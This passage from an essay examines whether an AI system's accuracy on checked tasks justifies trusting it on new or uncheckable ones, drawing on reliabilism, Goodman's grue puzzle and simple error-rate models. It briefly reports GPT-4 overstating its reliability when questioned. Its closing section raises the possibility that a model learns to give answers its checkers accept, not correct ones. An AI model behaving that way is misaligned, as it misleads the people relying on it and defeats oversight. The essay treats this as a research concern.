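Whether users notice poor taste depends on how much they know about the subject. Anyone can tell that a website is boring, and Mollick needed no expertise in poetry to reject the bell-ringing game. But only someone who knows Auden's criticism would realize that an explanation ignores it. The original authors saw at once that the agents' data was hand-picked, but a manager who wanted a quick answer would have seen a complete paper with working code and honestly reported results.

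For most users, poor judgment is probably harder to notice than a simple error. Anyone who checks a sign error can confirm that it is wrong, but people can look at the same poor decision and disagree about whether it was a mistake. Even with full logs of what the agents did, Kirgis and colleagues could not agree on whether the agents had lacked creativity, reasoned badly or become stuck on an early conclusion. A user who can't tell that a decision was poor will count the task as a success and be more willing to hand over the next one.

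## When past accuracy supports trust on a new task

People who give an AI system a new task because its earlier work was good are relying on an argument, though they rarely spell it out:

1. The system was right on the tasks of kind A that people have checked.
2. Task B is similar to A.
3. A system that is reliable on one task is reliable on similar tasks.
4. Therefore people can trust the system with B.

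A model's accuracy on task A supports trust on task B only if the tasks are similar for the model, but people who judge that B is similar to A normally mean that the tasks are similar for humans.

Suppose A is decoding a cipher with a shift of 1, which GPT-4 did correctly 82% of the time, and B is decoding one with a shift of 2, which it did correctly 2% of the time. The argument for trusting it on B because of its record on A needs two claims: the tasks are similar, and reliability carries over between similar tasks. In the human sense of "similar", the first claim is true but the second is false. In the model sense, the second is true almost by definition, but the first is false. The argument looks sound only to someone who switches between the two senses without noticing.

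Tasks that seem similar to people are often similar for a model too. For example, if one maze is easier than another for a model, people will usually find it easier too. Someone who reasons from similarity will then be right, but it is hard to know in advance when the two kinds of similarity match.

### Reliable at what?

The argument resembles reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly take this view of machine learning, since they use systems whose workings they can't see. Durán (2025) defends a version called computational reliabilism against the view that justification requires an algorithm's internal workings to be transparent. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), supporters of computational reliabilism look for evidence of reliability in a system's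 design and maintenance, its use of established science, and its acceptance by scientists and the public.

Past accuracy can be a good reason to trust a tool, and most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. But a language model does thousands of tasks rather than one, so someone who calls it reliable has to say which tasks it is reliable at.

Reliabilists have struggled with that question since long before language models. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is plainly justified, so reliabilists need the process behind it to be reliable. But the exact sequence of events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and reliability belongs to types of process that can happen again.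 Her act of seeing belongs to endlessly many types:

- Forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable.
- Judging that a maple is near from the distinctive look of its leaves, which is much more reliable.
- Naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable. (The obstruction in this case is a pane of glass.)

Conee and Feldman demand a principled rule for choosing the type that counts. Without one, they argue, a reliabilist is like a racing expert who explains every victory by saying that "the suitable type" of horse won, then decides after the race which type that was. They consider choosing the type by everyday categories, scientific categories or the context of the conversation, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Narrowing the type helps only up to a point, because the narrowest type contains only the case at hand. Its reliability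 is either 100% or zero, and nobody knows which until someone checks the answer.

A user who knows a model's track record has the same trouble. Suppose the user has checked 100 answers on each of three tasks from the invented model described at the start, whose accuracy depends on whether the material is typed or photographed. The model got 99 right when adding up typed prices, 98 when proofreading typed letters and 58 when proofreading photographed letters. The user now wants it to add up a photographed receipt.

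| The owner treats the receipt as | Checked tasks of that kind | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Typed prices | 99% |
| Office work | All three | 85% |
| Photographed material | Photographed letters | 58% |

Each figure is a correct summary of the same 300 answers. The model's true success rate on receipts is 60%, so only the last grouping gives a good prediction. A careful owner might have noticed that photographs mattered, because accuracy at proofreading fell by 40 points when the letters were photographed. If the owner had checked only typed work, the record would have contained no sign of this.

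The user has an easier problem than the philosophers do. Conee and Feldman want the one type that determines in every case whether a belief is justified. A user only needs a grouping that predicts well, and can test groupings against results.

### Luggage and emeralds

It may seem that a closer look at two tasks would show whether they are really alike. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that no amount of looking could show this. Any two things share some property, and no two things share all of them. Counting shared properties doesn't help either. If every possible group of things counts as a property, then among n things any two have exactly

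2^(n − 2)

properties in common. With three things, for example, any two belong together in two groups: the pair itself and the group of all three. Every pair comes out equally alike until someone decides which properties are important, and that depends on the purpose. At an airport check-in, a spectator sorts the luggage by shape and color, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about owner and destination. None of them is wrong about which bags are alike.

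GPT-4's accuracy on a task depended partly on how often the task appears on the web. Few people would think to sort ciphers by how common they are online.

Goodman made a related point about prediction. If the measurements in an experiment lie on a straight line, they also lie on countless curves that give different values for the next measurement. He noted that whatever happens will resemble the past in some way, so we can't choose among the curves just by assuming that the future will be like the past. Similarly, a perfect record fits many accounts of what a system can do, and those accounts imply different results on new tasks.

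Goodman's best-known example is the invented word "grue", which describes anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds not examined by then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates that are projectible, meaning fit for extending to new cases, from those that aren't. Goodman's own test was entrenchment, a predicate's history of use in predictions, which is long for "green" and nonexistent for "grue".

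That test works poorly for language models. "GPT-4 can add in the bases that programmers use" sounds as contrived as "grue", but it was closer to the truth than the more natural "GPT-4 can add in any base". Categories such as adding and decoding became entrenched through long experience of what people can do, so they may not suit a system that learned differently.

Goodman suspected that people learn what to call similar from which predictions succeed, rather than using similarity to make predictions. This suggests testing a model on many tasks, seeing which successes go together, and treating those tasks as alike. The 19 ratings of task demands are an attempt at this, and they predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks moderately well.

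### Three hundred answers without a mistake

A long clean record feels like strong evidence, and for the work it covers it is. If a system's error rate is p, its chance of getting n independent answers right in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If the true error rate were 0.99%, the chance of getting 300 answers with no errors would be about 5%, and at higher error rates it would be lower. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a shortcut for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in n operations. If n is above 30, they can take 3/n as the upper 95% confidence limit on the complication's rate. For 300 operations or 300 answers, that limit is 1%.

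The limit applies to the mix of work that the 300 answers came from. Suppose a fifth of next month's work is of a kind absent from that mix, and the model fails half of it. Let s be the share of unfamiliar work, a the error rate on familiar work and b the error rate on unfamiliar work:

overall error rate = (1 − s) × a + s × b

Even if the model makes no mistakes on familiar work, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, ten times the limit. The table gives the overall error rate for other values, again assuming no mistakes on familiar work.

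| Share of work that is unfamiliar | Model fails 10% of it | Fails half | Fails all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 20% |

Checking more answers of the old kind would not reveal the problem. With 3,000 clean answers, the upper limit on the error rate for familiar work drops to 0.1%, but the overall error rate is still 10%. Bad luck also doesn't explain why the 300 answers included no unfamiliar work. If they had been a random sample of next month's work, the chance that none involved unfamiliar work would be 0.8^300, effectively zero.

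A good record can itself cause such a shift. People check a system's work on a few familiar tasks, become confident, and then give it different ones just as they stop checking.

### Known points on a line

Gans's economic model of jagged intelligence represents the same problem by placing tasks along a line and giving each a number as its right answer. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and has to estimate the rest. Gans assumes that right answers vary randomly along the line, so that the squared difference between the answers to two tasks a distance d apart averages d. Neighboring tasks tend to have similar answers, but the answer can change even over a short distance.

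If two known points are X apart, a task between them that is d from the left point is X − d from the right one.

1. If the AI copied the answer from the left point, its squared error would average d. If it copied from the right point, the average would be X − d.
2. These two errors are independent, because the answer wanders independently on each side of the task. The best estimate therefore combines both answers and gives more weight to the nearer point.
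3. When independent estimates are combined in the best way, the inverses of their squared errors add up. Writing σ² for the expected squared error of the combined estimate, 1/σ² = 1/d + 1/(X − d).

Rearranging gives

σ² = d(X − d) / X

The expected squared error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it is X/4 for a gap of width X. Its average over the gap is X/6. In the middle of a gap 8 units wide it is 2, compared with 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units wide.

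If there are λ known points per unit of line, scattered at random, the average gap is 1/λ. But more tasks fall in wide gaps than in narrow ones, as with the long spans of his bridge, and the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Dividing by 6 gives the average error over all tasks:

average σ² = 1 / (3λ)

Because users see only this average, they have to use the AI for every task or for none. With one known point per unit, the average error is 0.33. A user who tolerates errors up to 0.3 will sensibly refuse the AI, although by Gans's formulas its error is below 0.3 on about 57% of tasks. If the user tolerates errors up to 0.4, they will use it for all tasks, including those in the middle of the widest gaps.

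The model isn't based on data, and it arranges tasks by how closely their answers are related, which users don't know. A person would order ciphers by the size of the shift, placing a shift of 2 exactly between shifts of 1 and 3. GPT-4 could usually decode both of those, so the person might expect it to decode a shift of 2 as well.

### Better models and narrower gaps

Better models might fill these gaps. Gans treats progress as an increase in the number of known points. He proves that this never increases the error on any task, and that the gaps stay as uneven as before relative to their average width. The figures below follow from his formulas.

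| Known points per unit | Average squared error | Tasks in gaps over 3 units wide | Tasks in gaps over 3 times the average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.7% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.01% | 20% |

Gans stresses the last column, which is why he says jaggedness survives scaling. The column before it matters more for someone whose tolerance for error stays the same, and in that column the dangerous gaps almost disappear. His model therefore supports the optimists more than his summary suggests.

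The optimistic result depends on new points landing evenly along the line. Gans notes that real coverage is uneven, so some regions could remain hard even for very large systems. People also give better AI systems more serious work, where they tolerate less error. In Gans's model, the share of tasks that are too risky depends on coverage multiplied by the error a user can tolerate, so if coverage doubles while tolerance halves, that share stays the same.

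Developers could start by filling the widest gaps between known points. Spacing the points evenly instead of scattering them randomly would halve the average error, as would doubling the number of points. But someone has to find the gaps first. Each new model is also a different system, so most of the track record it inherits consists of its predecessor's answers.

### People are uneven too

Employers and examiners also trust people with new tasks after seeing them do a few similar ones. A driving test takes less than an hour and covers a few roads, but the license lets someone drive for decades on roads the examiner has never seen. If the same reasoning applies to machines, it would be odd to demand more evidence before trusting them.

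Examiners use the same logic when they test people, but they also know from long experience which human abilities usually go together, so they can test a few and infer the rest. That knowledge may not apply when a model passes an exam written for people. In the small experiment with unlabeled answers, respondents predicted people's next answers better than models', which suggests that this difference between people and models is real.

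Competent people also tend to notice when a task is beyond their ability. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, note that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognize the limits of its reliability in a particular case. They want AI systems to indicate when an answer is uncertain or outside their reliable range, explain what the user should do about it, and keep doing so when the user pushes back. GPT-4 did nearly the opposite when consultants questioned its advice on the clothing brands.

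A system that met this standard would spare users much of the guesswork about how similar two tasks are. But its warnings would need a track record too. Even if they were accurate on tasks of kind A, users would still have to ask whether they would be equally accurate on tasks of kind B.

### A wider record, or a fresh sample

A record of correct answers is stronger evidence when it covers more kinds of task. Suppose the 300 correct answers came from 300 different kinds, drawn at random from everything a user might ask for. The 1% limit would then apply to new kinds drawn from the same pool. If the answers came from 30 kinds, ten from each, the user would have only 30 draws to learn from, and the model could still be bad at up to about 10% of kinds. If they all came from one kind, the user would learn almost nothing about the others.

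So the number of kinds of question matters more than the number of answers, but the kinds have to differ in ways that affect the model's accuracy. An owner who checked typed questions on 300 topics would have a varied record by human standards, but no evidence of how well the model handles photographs. The test questions must also be chosen at random, and people seldom choose them that way.

Testing B itself is usually better. If the model fails half of B, five checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, while 3,000 more checks of A can't reveal any failures on B. Showing that B is safe takes longer, since ruling out a failure rate above 1% again requires about 300 correct answers in a row.

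Users don't need to know that B is a separate kind of work if they check a random sample of the work they currently hand over, because the sample will include each kind roughly in proportion to its share. In the example where a fifth of the work is unfamiliar, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding an error. Users have to keep sampling because the work keeps changing, and they are still likely to miss kinds that are rare but important.

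People may still not do it. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker who gives a task to AI decides how much effort to spend on checking the result, and redoes the task after finding an error. The task then succeeds with probability

AI's success rate + AI's error rate × share of errors caught × worker's success rate

In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. The success rate on delegated tasks rises from 65% without checking to 78% if the worker catches half of the AI's errors, and to 91% if the worker catches them all.

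The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. When the AI improves from 90% to 99% right, each check is worth a tenth as much but takes just as long, so a sensible worker who spends their own time on checking will check less or stop. A good record on A therefore weakens the incentive to look for failures on B. An employer who is harmed more by mistakes might want the checks to continue. The paper also finds sharp thresholds, where a slightly lower ability to spot errors makes a worker switch from checking AI output to accepting it unread.

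### When nobody can check the answers

All of this assumes that a checker can recognize a wrong answer. If checkers catch only a share c of the errors, a record in which they found none supports a weaker limit:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / (c × n)

Suppose people check 300 AI answers and find no errors. The 95% upper limit on the AI's error rate is about 1% if they catch every error, 2% if they catch half and 10% if they catch a tenth. If they catch only one error in 100, the limit is 100%, so the clean record can't rule out any error rate at that confidence level.

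People who supervise a system more capable than themselves may be unable to tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one, like the people who discussed difficult questions with an AI assistant and got no feedback. This could happen with research judgment, long-range plans, and advice whose results take years to appear. Supervisors can still check some work they couldn't do themselves. A computer can check a Lean proof, however hard it was to find, so nobody has to rely on the accuracy of past proofs.

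Computational reliabilism seems to offer the rule that when a person and a system disagree, we should defer to whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* objects that in many high-stakes uses it is unclear which is more reliable. If nobody can check the answers to task B, no track record on B could settle that question.

Scientists who use generative models have worked around some of these problems, but only by drawing on what they already know. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and attaches confidence scores to its predictions. Biologists interpret these scores using their knowledge that some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. The paper concludes that it may be impossible to use a generative model reliably where scientists lack comparable knowledge of their subject.

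Goodman's puzzle about emeralds applies to two descriptions of an AI system, "it gives right answers" and "it gives answers that its checkers accept". On tasks where checkers catch every error, both descriptions lead to the same predictions, so a perfect record supports them equally. Their predictions differ only on tasks that nobody can check. The second description is plausible because much of a model's training rewards answers that human raters or automatic checks accept.

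Using past accuracy to justify trust on tasks people can't check assumes that the model handles those tasks much as it handles the ones they can check. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the test would require the missing answers, but indirect evidence is possible. Events sometimes show years later whether an answer was right. Understanding how a model produces its answers might reveal that it works the same way on both kinds of task. Researchers can also have non-experts supervise a system on questions that experts can mark afterwards, which would at least measure how many errors such supervisors miss.
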